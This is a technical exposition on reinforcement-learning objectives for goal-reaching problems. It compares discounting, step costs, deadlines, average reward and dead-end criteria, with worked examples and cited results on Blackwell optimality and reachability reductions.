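| Steady | 1 | 0.349 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.091 |
| Variable | 1 | 0.505 | 0.989 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Risky | 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.899 | 0.9 | 0.450 |
| Slow | 1 | 0.122 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.048 |

Under the plain goal reward, three of the routes tie. The other four objectives rank the routes in four different orders.

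### Discounting

If each step of delay multiplies the goal reward by $\gamma$, arriving at step $T$ is worth $\gamma^T$. The value of a policy is then

$$V_\gamma^\pi = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T], \qquad \text{with } \gamma^\infty = 0.$$

Some authors use $\gamma^{T-1}$, which divides every value by $\gamma$ and leaves the ranking unchanged. Another variant gives the agent a reward of $1-\gamma$ for every step it spends at the goal. If the agent stays there after arriving, its discounted return is $(1-\gamma)(\gamma^T + \gamma^{T+1} + \dots) = \gamma^T$, so the objective is the same.

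For the state with the actions Go, Try and Wait, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V = \gamma \max\left\{\,1,\ \ \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 V,\ \ V\,\right\},$$

and its only solution is $V = \gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three actions are worth 0.9, 0.855 and 0.81. Go is the only greedy action, so a greedy agent can no longer wait forever.

In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) describe discounting as a model of random interruptions. At every step, something outside the agent's control, such as someone switching a robot off or its engine failing, ends the run with probability $1-\gamma$. The discounted goal reward therefore equals the undiscounted goal reward in a world with such interruptions. They add that the model may be inaccurate if the risk of interruption depends on the state or the action.

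A designer who discounts only to break a tie has no such interruptions in mind, but the agent acts as if they were real. It may then give up some certainty of arriving in order to arrive sooner. The risky route has a higher value than the slow one if $0.9\gamma > \gamma^{20}$, which holds when

$$\gamma < 0.9^{1/19} \approx 0.9945.$$

More generally, arriving in $m$ steps with probability $p$ has a higher value than certain arrival in $n > m$ steps if $\gamma < p^{1/(n-m)}$. On the staircase, the lift saves 19 steps but has a one-in-a-thousand risk of trapping the agent forever, so it has a higher value than the careful climb for every $\gamma$ below about 0.99995. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent would take the lift.

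Discounting also favours unpredictable arrival times. With $\gamma = 0.9$, arriving at step 11 instead of step 1 lowers the reward by 0.586, but arriving at step 21 instead of step 11 lowers it by only 0.204. An equal chance of arriving ten steps early or ten steps late is therefore worth more than arriving on time. In mathematical terms, $\gamma^T$ is a convex function of $T$, so by Jensen's inequality

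$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] \ge \gamma^{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

The variable route takes 11 steps on average, one more than the steady route, but it has the same discounted value as guaranteed arrival after about 6.5 steps.

Even an infinite average arrival time need not give a policy a low value. The agent that takes Go with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$ arrives at step $k$ with probability $1/(k(k+1))$, so

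$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] = \sum_{k=1}^\infty \frac{\gamma^k}{k(k+1)} = 1 + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ln(1-\gamma).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 0.744, more than the 0.729 for certain arrival in three steps. If the agent instead takes Go with probability $1/(t+1)^2$, every term is halved and the value is 0.372. This policy has a higher value than the steady route, even though half of its runs never end.

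Economists study the same effect with time lotteries, which pay a fixed prize at a random date. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022) calls a person risk-seeking over time if they like every such lottery at least as much as receiving the prize on the lottery's average date. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) points out that expected discounted utility always implies this attitude, but cites an experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues in which only 2.9% of subjects were risk-seeking in all five choices between time lotteries, and 12.4% were risk-averse in all five. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) explains such risk aversion with a discount function that is concave for short delays and convex for long ones.

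A designer who values punctuality could therefore minimise $\mathbb{E}[\beta^T]$ instead, for some $\beta > 1$, which penalises each further step of delay more than the last. With $\beta = 1.1$, this objective is 2.59 for the steady route and 4.25 for the variable route. It can be very strict. With $\beta = 2$, it is infinite even for Try, which needs only two steps on average.

### The limit as the discount factor approaches one

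Both distortions disappear if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Write $\varepsilon = 1-\gamma$, let $p$ be the probability that a policy arrives, and let $L$ be its average arrival time in the runs that do arrive. For a fixed $T$, $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ is $1 - \varepsilon T$ plus terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. Averaging over runs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] = p\,(1 - \varepsilon L) + O(\varepsilon^2).$$

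This holds for any stationary policy in a finite problem. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* proves a version for runs of at most $H$ steps, with an error of at most $\tfrac12(H-1)(H-2)\,\varepsilon^2$ for every policy.

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, a difference in $p$ eventually outweighs any difference in $L$. The agent therefore maximises its probability of arrival first and uses time only to break ties, choosing the policy with the smaller $L$. The spread of arrival times affects only the terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. The expansion gives $1 - 11\varepsilon$ for the variable route and $1 - 10\varepsilon$ for the steady route, which has the higher value once $\gamma$ is above about 0.98.

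A policy that is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1 is called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has one. The difference in value between two stationary policies is a ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$, so unless it is always zero, it changes sign only finitely often. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so beyond some discount factor their ranking no longer changes. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes how the discount factors from 0 to 1 fall into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

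The same policy can be optimal on separate segments. Suppose policy A arrives at step 1 with probability 0.27, at step 3 with probability 0.6, and otherwise never. Policy B arrives at step 2 with probability 0.84 and otherwise never. The difference between their values is

$$0.27\gamma + 0.6\gamma^3 - 0.84\gamma^2 = 0.6\,\gamma\,(\gamma - 0.5)(\gamma - 0.9).$$

Policy A is better than policy B when the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 0.5 or above 0.9, and B is better in between. A designer who gets A with $\gamma = 0.4$ can't conclude that a higher $\gamma$ would also give A.

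Grand-Clément and Petrik's *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. This number can be higher than the discount factor from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, because a policy that isn't Blackwell optimal may tie with it at a higher one. In one of the paper's examples, action $a_1$ is optimal for every $\gamma$ from $1/2$ upwards, but $a_3$ is also optimal at $\gamma = 3/4$, so a solver might return $a_3$ there even though it isn't Blackwell optimal.

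An agent will choose a slower policy that is more likely to arrive only if $1-\gamma$ is smaller than roughly the gain in probability divided by the extra time. For the careful climb and the lift, that is $0.001/19$, or about $5 \times 10^{-5}$. If the only alternative to the lift were the reckless climb, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average, $1-\gamma$ would have to be below about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. No single discount factor is high enough for every problem, because the extra time can be arbitrarily long and the gain in probability arbitrarily small.

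Dewanto and Gallagher stress that the threshold is hard to find even when the transition probabilities and rewards are known, and that it varies between problems of the same family. In one small navigation task they estimated it at about 0.83. Guarantees that cover every problem of a given size require $\gamma$ to be much closer to 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently* derives one such bound. For just three states, counting each moment of a run as a separate state, and probabilities in tenths, it requires $1-\gamma$ to be below about $4 \times 10^{-52}$. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) works on better bounds and extends them to two-player games. A bound that holds for every MDP obtained by fixing one player's policy also holds for the game.

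Choosing an extremely high $\gamma$ doesn't work on an ordinary computer, because standard double-precision arithmetic rounds $1 - 10^{-17}$ to exactly 1, which restores the tie. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore recommend a discount factor above the threshold but not too close to 1. Another way to put success first is to score success and speed separately. Rasper (2022), in *Towards Undiscounted Q-Learning*, proposes learning two value functions with different discount factors and comparing actions by the more important one first.

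*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* tests the predicted order of priorities on language models that solve mathematics problems. A correct answer earned $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model used to reason. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, discounting shortened Qwen2.5 7B's average response from 218 to 170 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On a set of olympiad problems, Phi-4's responses became a third shorter and its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.7%. For each model, the researchers tried several discount factors and kept only settings that matched the undiscounted accuracy in training. The experiment therefore shows that suitable discount factors existed for these tasks, but not that a designer could have known them in advance. In a separate test with a smaller model, lower discount factors shortened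 responses further but could reduce accuracy.

The researchers also had to decide which steps to discount. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 0.5% to 1%. The models sometimes left out formatting tags that the automatic checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

### A cost for every step

Instead of shrinking the reward, a designer can subtract a fixed cost $c$ for every step until the run ends. If $D$ is the number of steps in the run, whether it ends in success or failure, the value of a policy is

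$$V^\pi = p - c\,\mathbb{E}[D].$$

For a policy that is certain to arrive, this is $1 - c\,\mathbb{E}[T]$. For every positive $c$, these policies rank in the same order, from shortest to longest average arrival time, so even the vanishing cost $\delta$ in the proof about the best proper policy could break ties. The steady route ranks above the variable one because it arrives one step sooner on average. A policy with an infinite average arrival time has a value of minus infinity.

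The size of $c$ matters once a run can end in failure. A failure after one step is worth $-c$, while a success after $n$ steps is worth $1 - cn$, so the failure has the higher value if

$$n > 1 + \frac{1}{c}.$$

With a step penalty of $c = 0.1$, failing after one step is worth −0.1 and succeeding after 12 steps is worth −0.2. A robot in a maze would do better to jump into a pit that ends the run than to walk 12 steps to the exit. This can't happen under discounting, where a failure is worth 0 and a success is always worth more than 0. If the designer penalizes steps but gives no reward for the goal, even a success after two steps is worth less than a failure after one.

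A designer can lower $c$ or add a penalty for failure. *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* (ICLR Blogposts) uses a version of the standard test problem Cliff Walking in which an ordinary step costs 1 and a step onto the cliff costs 100. The penalty determines how many extra steps the agent will take to avoid a fall, so the designer still has to choose how to trade time against safety. If a failure traps the agent instead of ending the run, step costs accumulate forever, and any chance of such a failure makes the expected cost infinite.

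*Learning to Reason Efficiently* treats a small step cost as equivalent to discounting. For policies that are certain to arrive, this is true to first order, because $\gamma^T \approx 1 - (1-\gamma)T$, which is the effect of a step cost of $1-\gamma$. If policies can fail, the two objectives can rank policies with the same success probability differently, because discounting penalises only the length of successful runs, while a step cost also penalises the length of failed ones. Suppose two policies each succeed half the time, after 10 steps, but one fails after 1 step and the other after 100. Their discounted values are equal, but a step cost favours the one that fails sooner. For a language model, the step cost may be the better description, since tokens spent on a wrong answer also cost money.

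Combining a step cost with a discount factor brings back the bias towards unpredictable arrival. For a policy that is certain to arrive, the expected total cost is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t c\right] = c\,\frac{1 - \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]}{1-\gamma},$$

which ranks policies exactly as discounting alone does. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, the steady route costs 6.5 and the variable route costs 5.0. Only an undiscounted step cost ranks policies by their average arrival time.

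### A deadline

With a deadline of $H$ steps, the agent earns 1 if it arrives by step $H$ and 0 otherwise, so the value of a policy is $\Pr(T \le H)$. Try has a value of $1 - (1/2)^H$, which is 0.999 for $H = 10$. Waiting 1,000 steps before going has a value of 0 if the deadline is 1,000 and 1 if it is 1,001.

All arrivals before the deadline score the same, as the steady and slow routes do in the table. *Learning to Reason Efficiently* points out that when a language model has a token limit and no discount, its expected reward is the probability of a correct answer within the limit. On GSM8K the limit was 786 tokens, and the Qwen2.5 7B model trained without a discount used 218 on average. Most of its answers were probably well within the limit, so making them shorter would earn no extra reward.

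Arriving after the deadline is worth nothing. With a deadline of 20 time steps, certain arrival at step 21 is worth less than a 1% chance of arriving at step 1. The best action can also depend on the time left. At the bottom of the staircase, a climber with 20 time steps left should take the stairs, but one with 19 left should take the lift. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball player, for whom a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds.

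For policies that are certain to arrive, discounting, step costs and deadlines all depend on the probabilities $\Pr(T > k)$ of still being outside the goal. For discounting, the relation is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] = \sum_{k=0}^\infty (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^k \Pr(T > k).$$

A deadline uses only the probability for $k = H$. A step cost weights all the probabilities equally, and discounting gives the most weight to early steps. So a policy that is at least as likely as another to have arrived by every step is at least as good under all three objectives. This is true of Go compared with Try. The variable route is more likely than the steady route to have arrived by each of steps 1 to 9 but less likely by each of steps 10 to 20, so which route is better can depend on the objective.

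### Restarting after each run

Many agents perform the same task again and again, so a designer may care about the number of successes per step. The usual model of a run can't measure this. The agent stays at the goal after arriving and earns at most one reward, so its average reward per step over an infinite future is 0 under every policy. Dewanto and Gallagher instead add a reset action that takes the agent from the end of one run to the start of the next. If the reset takes one step, the long-run average reward is

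$$\frac{p}{\mathbb{E}[D] + 1},$$

because $n$ runs produce about $pn$ successes in $n(\mathbb{E}[D]+1)$ steps. Go earns $1/2$ per step and Try earns $1/3$. An agent that always waits never finishes a run and earns 0.

Among policies that are certain to arrive, the average reward gives the same ranking as a step cost, since both depend only on $\mathbb{E}[T]$. When a run can fail, the average reward favours quick attempts. A route that takes one step and succeeds only 10% of the time produces 0.05 successes per step, slightly more than the slow route, which always succeeds. This suits a robot that picks parts out of a bin and can try again after a miss, but it would be a poor objective for steering a surgeon's needle.

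A failure that prevents any restart has the opposite effect. The lift's passenger could expect 999 successful trips before becoming trapped, but the average reward over an infinite future would still be 0. The careful climb averages $1/21$, and even the reckless climb has a small positive average. If someone could repair the lift and release the passenger reasonably soon after each failure, the lift would have the highest average of the three.

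A delay that happens only once also has no effect on the average reward. An agent that waits 1,000 steps before its first run and then takes Go in every run has the same long-run average as one that never waits.

Average reward is a long-standing alternative to discounting. In *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, Schwartz (1993) argued that researchers had no real need for discounting and proposed R-learning, a method that maximises undiscounted performance. In an example that Rasper discusses, one choice gives a reward of 1,000 immediately and then −1 at every later step, and another gives nothing immediately and then 1 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first choice has a discounted value of 901 and the second has 99. The second has the higher discounted value only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.998, but its average reward is 1 per step, compared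 with −1 for the first.

### From discounted rewards to goals

Geometric termination, described earlier, turns a discounted problem into an SSP problem in which every policy is proper. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar method when the discount factor varies between states. It replaces every factor with the largest one, $\gamma_{\max}$, and sends the agent from state $s$ to a zero-value final state with probability $1 - \gamma(s)/\gamma_{\max}$. It also multiplies the reward in $s$ by $\gamma_{\max}/\gamma(s)$ to make up for the chance of losing it.

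ICLR Blogposts turns any discounted reward problem into one of maximising the probability of reaching a goal. The designer rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and adds two final states, success and failure. At each step, the process continues as before with probability $\gamma$ and stops with probability $1-\gamma$. When it stops after action $a$ in state $s$, it moves to success with probability $r(s,a)$ and to failure otherwise.

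The process is still running at step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so it stops there and succeeds with probability $\gamma^t(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[r_t]$. Adding up over all steps gives

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The right-hand side is the discounted total times a constant, so the same policies are optimal in both problems. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that earns 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards has a discounted total of 1, while a policy that earns 0.2 at every step has a total of 2. In the new problem, the first policy succeeds only if the process stops at the first step, which has probability 0.1. The second succeeds with probability 0.2, because the process is certain to stop eventually and the policy has that chance of success at whichever step it stops.

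Researchers had used similar conversions for two-player games long before. *A reduction from parity games to simple stochastic games* (2011) describes a classical chain of reductions from average-payoff games to discounted games, and then to games in which one player tries to reach a winning state. The value of a discounted game is at least 0 exactly when the probability of winning the corresponding reachability game is at least $1/2$. This fits the formula above, because rescaling rewards from the range $-B$ to $B$ moves 0 to $1/2$. *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (2024) relies on a related result by Andersson and Miltersen. It reduces average-payoff games with chance moves to "stopping" games, which are certain to end whatever the players do.

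The new goal problem has to be undiscounted. If a learning algorithm applies a second discount factor $\gamma'$, it solves the original problem with discount factor $\gamma\gamma'$, which may change the best policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the steady route has a higher value than the risky one. Adding $\gamma' = 0.99$ lowers the effective discount factor to about 0.98, and the risky route becomes better.

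The conversion is also of limited practical use so far. ICLR Blogposts compared Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action, on the original Cliff Walking problem with four goal-reaching methods on the converted one. Each method learned from 100,000 recorded steps. Q-learning soon reached the goal in every test, but the other methods struggled to match it. One possible reason is that the rescaled rewards are so close together. An ordinary step has a reward of 0.99 and a step at the goal has a reward of 1, so when the process stops away from the goal, it still counts as a success 99% of the time. An agent needs many runs to detect such a small difference. In a second problem, about swimming up a river, a goal-reaching method did at least as well as Q-learning when the river and the runs were long.

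*Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* also defines a proper policy more loosely than most of the literature, requiring only a positive chance of arrival. The lift is a proper policy under that definition, but its expected number of steps is infinite because it can trap its passenger forever. The post's claim that every proper policy has a finite expected cost therefore holds only under the usual, stricter definition.

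### From goals to discounted rewards

In the other direction, Alur and colleagues prove that there is no general way to convert the reachability objective into a discounted reward with the same optimal policies. Their theorem concerns a designer who knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, as is usual in reinforcement learning, and so must choose a reward and a discount factor that work for all possible transition probabilities. The result holds even if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far.

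In their counterexample, the agent makes one choice at the start. Action $a_1$ leads directly to the goal with probability $p_1$ and otherwise to a dead end. Action $a_2$ leads to a waiting room, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability $q$ at each step. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose $p_1 = 1$ and $q = 0$. Then $a_1$ is certain to reach the goal and $a_2$ never does, so the discounted reward must favour $a_1$ by some margin $\eta > 0$.
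2. Because of discounting, all rewards after some step $t$ together are worth less than $\eta/2$.
3. Now make $q$ positive but so small that the agent almost certainly stays in the waiting room for the first $t$ steps, and lower $p_1$ slightly below 1. The discounted values hardly change, so $a_1$ still has the higher value. But $a_2$ is now certain to reach the goal eventually and $a_1$ is not.

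For the ordinary discounted goal reward, the theorem reduces to the earlier observation that no discount factor is high enough for every problem. It also shows that a more elaborate reward doesn't help. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $p_1 = 0.999$ and $q = 0.001$, the discounted goal reward gives $a_1$ a value of 0.989 and $a_2$ a value of 0.089.

The difficulty arises because a slight change in a transition probability can abruptly change the probability of eventual arrival. If Wait led to the goal with probability $10^{-9}$ instead of 0, the undiscounted value of always waiting would jump from 0 to 1, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ its discounted value would rise only to about $10^{-7}$. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) notes that the impossibility also applies to translations that would keep policies only close to optimal.

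This theorem is consistent with the conversion by ICLR Blogposts, which goes in the opposite direction. The conversion turns a discounted problem into a special kind of goal problem, in which every run stops with a known probability of $1-\gamma$ at each step. The designer can add these random stops to a simulator without knowing any transition probabilities. In a general goal problem, however, the time to reach the goal depends on unknown probabilities such as $q$, so a discount factor chosen in advance may be too low.

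A designer who knows the transition probabilities can get around the theorem, because every finite problem has a Blackwell discount factor, and any higher discount factor gives a policy that maximises the probability of arrival. Alur and colleagues describe published methods with the same limitation, which translate more general goals into rewards but work only if a parameter, such as the discount factor, is above a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities. Users of one such method choose a large default value and hope it is sufficient.

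Average rewards avoid the need for a threshold. When the agent earns 1 at every step after it first reaches the goal, its long-run average reward is 1 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected average is its probability of arrival. Alur and colleagues use this to translate the reachability objective without knowing the transition probabilities. But the average ignores any finite delay, so going now still ties with going in 1,000 steps. Restarting the agent after each run breaks that tie, but then the average is no longer the probability of arrival. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* describes a method by Le and colleagues that maximises such averages by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1, so it doesn't have to choose a single discount factor.

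The theorem applies only to objectives that add up discounted rewards. Chang and Bansal avoid it by learning arrival probabilities directly, without a discount factor. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) keeps a discount factor but replaces the sum of rewards with a different Bellman equation, designed so that discounting doesn't change which states can reach the target. In its experiments, the learned values closely matched an undiscounted reference solution, but the paper doesn't prove that the learning method always converges.

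## When reaching the goal is not certain

Many tasks have dead ends that the agent can't be sure of avoiding. In these tasks no policy is proper, and a cost for every step doesn't help to choose among policies, because every policy has an infinite expected cost, whether its chance of getting stuck is one half or one in a billion.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) distinguishes this from an easier case, in which the agent starts in a known state and has a policy that avoids every dead end from there. That policy has a finite expected cost, so the SSP objective still makes sense. Value iteration over all states never converges, because the cost estimates for the dead ends rise forever. But search methods that update only the states the current greedy policy might visit can still find the optimum, because the greedy policy comes to avoid the dead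 ends as their estimates rise.

A designer could instead assign zero cost to dead ends. This keeps every total cost finite, but it can give failing a lower cost than reaching the goal. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example with two actions. The first succeeds with probability 0.95 and has an average cost of 1.1. The second has a cost of −1 at the first step, succeeds with probability 0.05 and has an average cost of −0.9. An agent that minimises expected cost chooses the second action.

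### Probability first, then cost

One response is to ignore costs and maximise the probability of arrival. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, describe this as an important objective for problems with unavoidable dead ends, which they say are common when actions may fail or resources are limited. Write $R^\pi(s) = \Pr(T < \infty \mid s_0 = s)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches the goal from $s$, and $R^*(s)$ for the highest such probability. Then $R^*(g) = 1$, dead ends have $R^* = 0$, and for other states

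$$R^*(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, R^*(s').$$

This is the reachability objective, so policies with the same probability of arrival are still tied. Kolobov and colleagues and Teichteil-Königsbuch independently proposed to break the tie by cost. Among the policies that maximise the probability of arrival, the agent chooses the one with the least expected cost over successful runs,

$$C^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, T < \infty,\ s_0 = s\right].$$

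Because this average leaves out failed runs, it stays finite even if dead ends are unavoidable.

When every step has a positive cost, the agent can compute such a policy in two stages. It first finds $R^*$ and keeps only the actions that attain the maximum in the equation above. It then solves

$$C^*(s) = \min_{a \text{ kept}} \left[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)\,R^*(s')}{R^*(s)}\, C^*(s')\right]$$

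for the states outside the goal with $R^*(s) > 0$. The fraction is the probability of moving to $s'$ given that the run will succeed. For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with $R^* = 0.9$ and a state with $R^* = 0.3$. Its own probability of success is 0.6, and three quarters of its successful runs go through the better state. Kolobov and colleagues show that these new transition probabilities define an ordinary SSP problem without dead ends, so the standard algorithms apply.

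The second stage also prevents the agent from waiting forever. If the only way out of a state succeeds with probability $3/4$, waiting and leaving both have $R^* = 3/4$. The first stage therefore keeps both actions. In the second stage, each wait adds to the cost, so the agent leaves at once.

*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) uses a variant that also counts the costs of failed runs until they enter a dead end. If two policies differ only in how long their failed runs last, this variant ranks the one that fails sooner higher, whereas counting only successful runs ranks them equally.

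All these rules put probability strictly first, so the agent accepts any increase in cost for any increase in the probability of success. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) illustrates this with a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. A bridge 10,000 metres upstream is perfectly safe. The person can also swim from any point on the bank. Each stroke moves them forward with probability 0.8, and otherwise the current carries them one position towards the waterfall. Suppose crossing takes five successful strokes and the swimmer starts 20 positions above the waterfall. The swimmer drowns only if 20 strokes fail before five succeed, which has a probability of about 1 in 21 billion, but an agent that puts probability first still walks to the bridge.

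### A price for failure

Kolobov and colleagues propose a finite penalty $D$ for failing instead. In their example, someone remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, but a much cheaper airline connection might not. Missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket, so the airline is the sensible choice. For mountaineers on Everest, by contrast, they treat the penalty for failure as infinite and put the probability of success first.

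With a finite penalty, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \min\left\{D,\ \min_a\left[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\right]\right\}.$$

The outer minimum lets the agent give up in any state by incurring a cost of $D$. Without this option, a state with a small chance of success could have a higher cost than a dead end. For example, suppose the state's only action costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$ and succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$. If the agent tries this action and takes the penalty when it fails, its expected cost is $\varepsilon(D+1) + (1-\varepsilon)D = D + \varepsilon$, which is more than the cost $D$ of giving up immediately.

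With a penalty of $D$, the agent will accept up to $0.01D$ in extra cost to raise its chance of success by one percentage point. In another of Kolobov and colleagues' examples, a safe action costs 3 and always succeeds, and a risky one costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The risky action has a total expected cost of $1 + D/2$. The agent therefore gives up if $D$ is below 2, takes the risky action if $D$ is between 2 and 4, and takes the safe one if $D$ is above 4. At $D = 4$ both actions have an expected cost of 3, so the agent is indifferent between always succeeding and succeeding half the time.

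A goal reward of 1 with a step cost of $c$ also sets how many extra steps a given increase in the probability of success is worth, as long as failed runs end. Maximising the probability of success minus $c$ times the expected number of steps gives the same ranking of policies as minimising expected total cost with a cost of 1 per step and $D = 1/c$ for failure.

For every finite problem there is a penalty above which the optimal policies are the same as when the probability of reaching the goal comes first. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to find this penalty, but say it is usually easy to guess. In their tests on standard planning problems, a penalty of $D = 500$ was always high enough, and solving the penalty version was at least ten times faster than the two-stage method.

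A penalty that is too low can reward cheap failures. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, compare a safe route that always succeeds at a cost of 20 with a risky one that succeeds with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25. When the risky route fails, it does so early, after a cost of only 5. With $D = 10$ its expected cost is

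$$0.4 \times 25 + 0.6 \times (5 + 10) = 19,$$

so the agent prefers it to the safe route, although it fails more often and costs more when it succeeds.

Roche and colleagues prefer to have the designer choose a minimum probability of success, $p_{\min}$, and let the agent minimise $C^\pi(s_0)$ subject to $R^\pi(s_0) \ge p_{\min}$. They have in mind tasks such as sending drones to a wildfire, where the flying time of a drone that crashes contributes nothing. In tests on two families of planning problems, this rule lowered the average cost of successful runs by 10% to 50%, compared with maximising the probability of success first. The lower required probabilities let the agent take riskier routes.

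The rule can still make an agent fail on purpose. Suppose an agent can repeat an action that succeeds with probability $1/2$ at each step, and can enter a dead end whenever it likes. If it keeps trying, it always succeeds, after 2 steps on average. If it enters the dead end after one failed try, it succeeds half the time, and its successful runs take 1 step. With $p_{\min} = 0.5$, the rule selects giving up, because the average then excludes the slower runs.

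### Bounding the influence of cost

A penalty that is high enough for one problem may be far too low for another. If the cheapest route to the goal costs more than $D$, the agent gives up at once, even if the route is certain to succeed. Freire and Delgado avoid this by limiting how much the cost of a run can matter. Their criterion, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), gives a run with total cost $C$ the utility

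$$U = u(C) + K_g\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the run reaches the goal}\},$$

where $u$ falls as $C$ rises but always stays between two numbers, $U_{\min}$ and $U_{\max}$. The agent maximises the expected value of $U$. Let $\Delta = U_{\max} - U_{\min}$. If $K_g > \Delta$, every successful run has a higher utility than every failed run, whatever the two cost.

The constant $K_g$ also limits how much probability of success the agent will give up to save costs. Let $R$ be the success probability of one policy and $R'$ the lower success probability of another. Even if the first policy is extremely expensive, its expected utility is at least $U_{\min} + K_g R$. Even if the second policy succeeds at no cost, its failed runs go on forever and have utility $U_{\min}$, so its expected utility is at most $U_{\min} + (\Delta + K_g)R'$. The agent can therefore prefer the second policy only if

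$$\frac{R'}{R} \ge \frac{K_g}{\Delta + K_g}.$$

With $\Delta = 1$ and $K_g = 89$, the bound is $89/90$. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 then never ranks below one that succeeds with probability less than 0.89, even if the first policy's cost is a million times higher.

*GUBS criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2023) turns this kind of bound into a general test. A rule has "α-strong" priority if, in every problem, it prefers one policy to another only when the first policy's success probability is at least $\alpha$ times the second's. Rules that put probability first satisfy this with $\alpha = 1$, and GUBS can satisfy it for any $\alpha$ below 1 with a suitable $K_g$. *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta e algoritmo de busca heurística* (Crispino, 2023) proves that no fixed penalty or discount factor guarantees any $\alpha$ above 0. For every penalty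 or discount factor, some problem has costs so high that a policy that never reaches the goal is rated at least as good as one that might.

However, limiting the influence of cost has a drawback. Freire and Delgado use $u(C) = e^{-0.1C}$ in their experiments. Once a run has reached a cost of 100, this utility is only about 0.000045, so further costs can hardly lower it. With $K_g = 1$, the agent will then accept any additional cost to raise its probability of success by 0.005% of its current value. Its choices therefore depend on the cost so far, and when that cost is high, the agent behaves almost as if the probability of success came first.

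### Rewards for success and speed

A designer may not know how much delay a higher probability of success is worth, but can still choose between two policies when one is better in both respects. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, consider problems with goals, obstacles that end the run, and ordinary "background" states. One policy dominates another if, at every time $t$, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and at most as likely to have hit an obstacle, and at least one of these probabilities differs between the policies at some time.

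Suppose the agent receives $r_{\text{back}}$ for every step in a background state, and $r_{\text{goal}}$ or $r_{\text{obs}}$ once, on entering a goal or an obstacle. With a discount factor $\gamma$, wandering forever is worth $W = r_{\text{back}}/(1-\gamma)$. Zhou and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is undominated if

$$r_{\text{obs}} < W < r_{\text{goal}}.$$

To see why, let $T$ be the time at which the run ends. A policy's value is

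$$W + (r_{\text{goal}} - W)\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T \mathbf{1}\{\text{goal}\}] - (W - r_{\text{obs}})\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T \mathbf{1}\{\text{obstacle}\}].$$

The bracketed factors multiplying the expectations are both positive. Reaching the goal earlier or more often raises the first expectation, and hitting obstacles later or less often lowers the second. A dominating policy therefore has a strictly higher value. The designer needs to know which states are good and bad, but not the transition probabilities.

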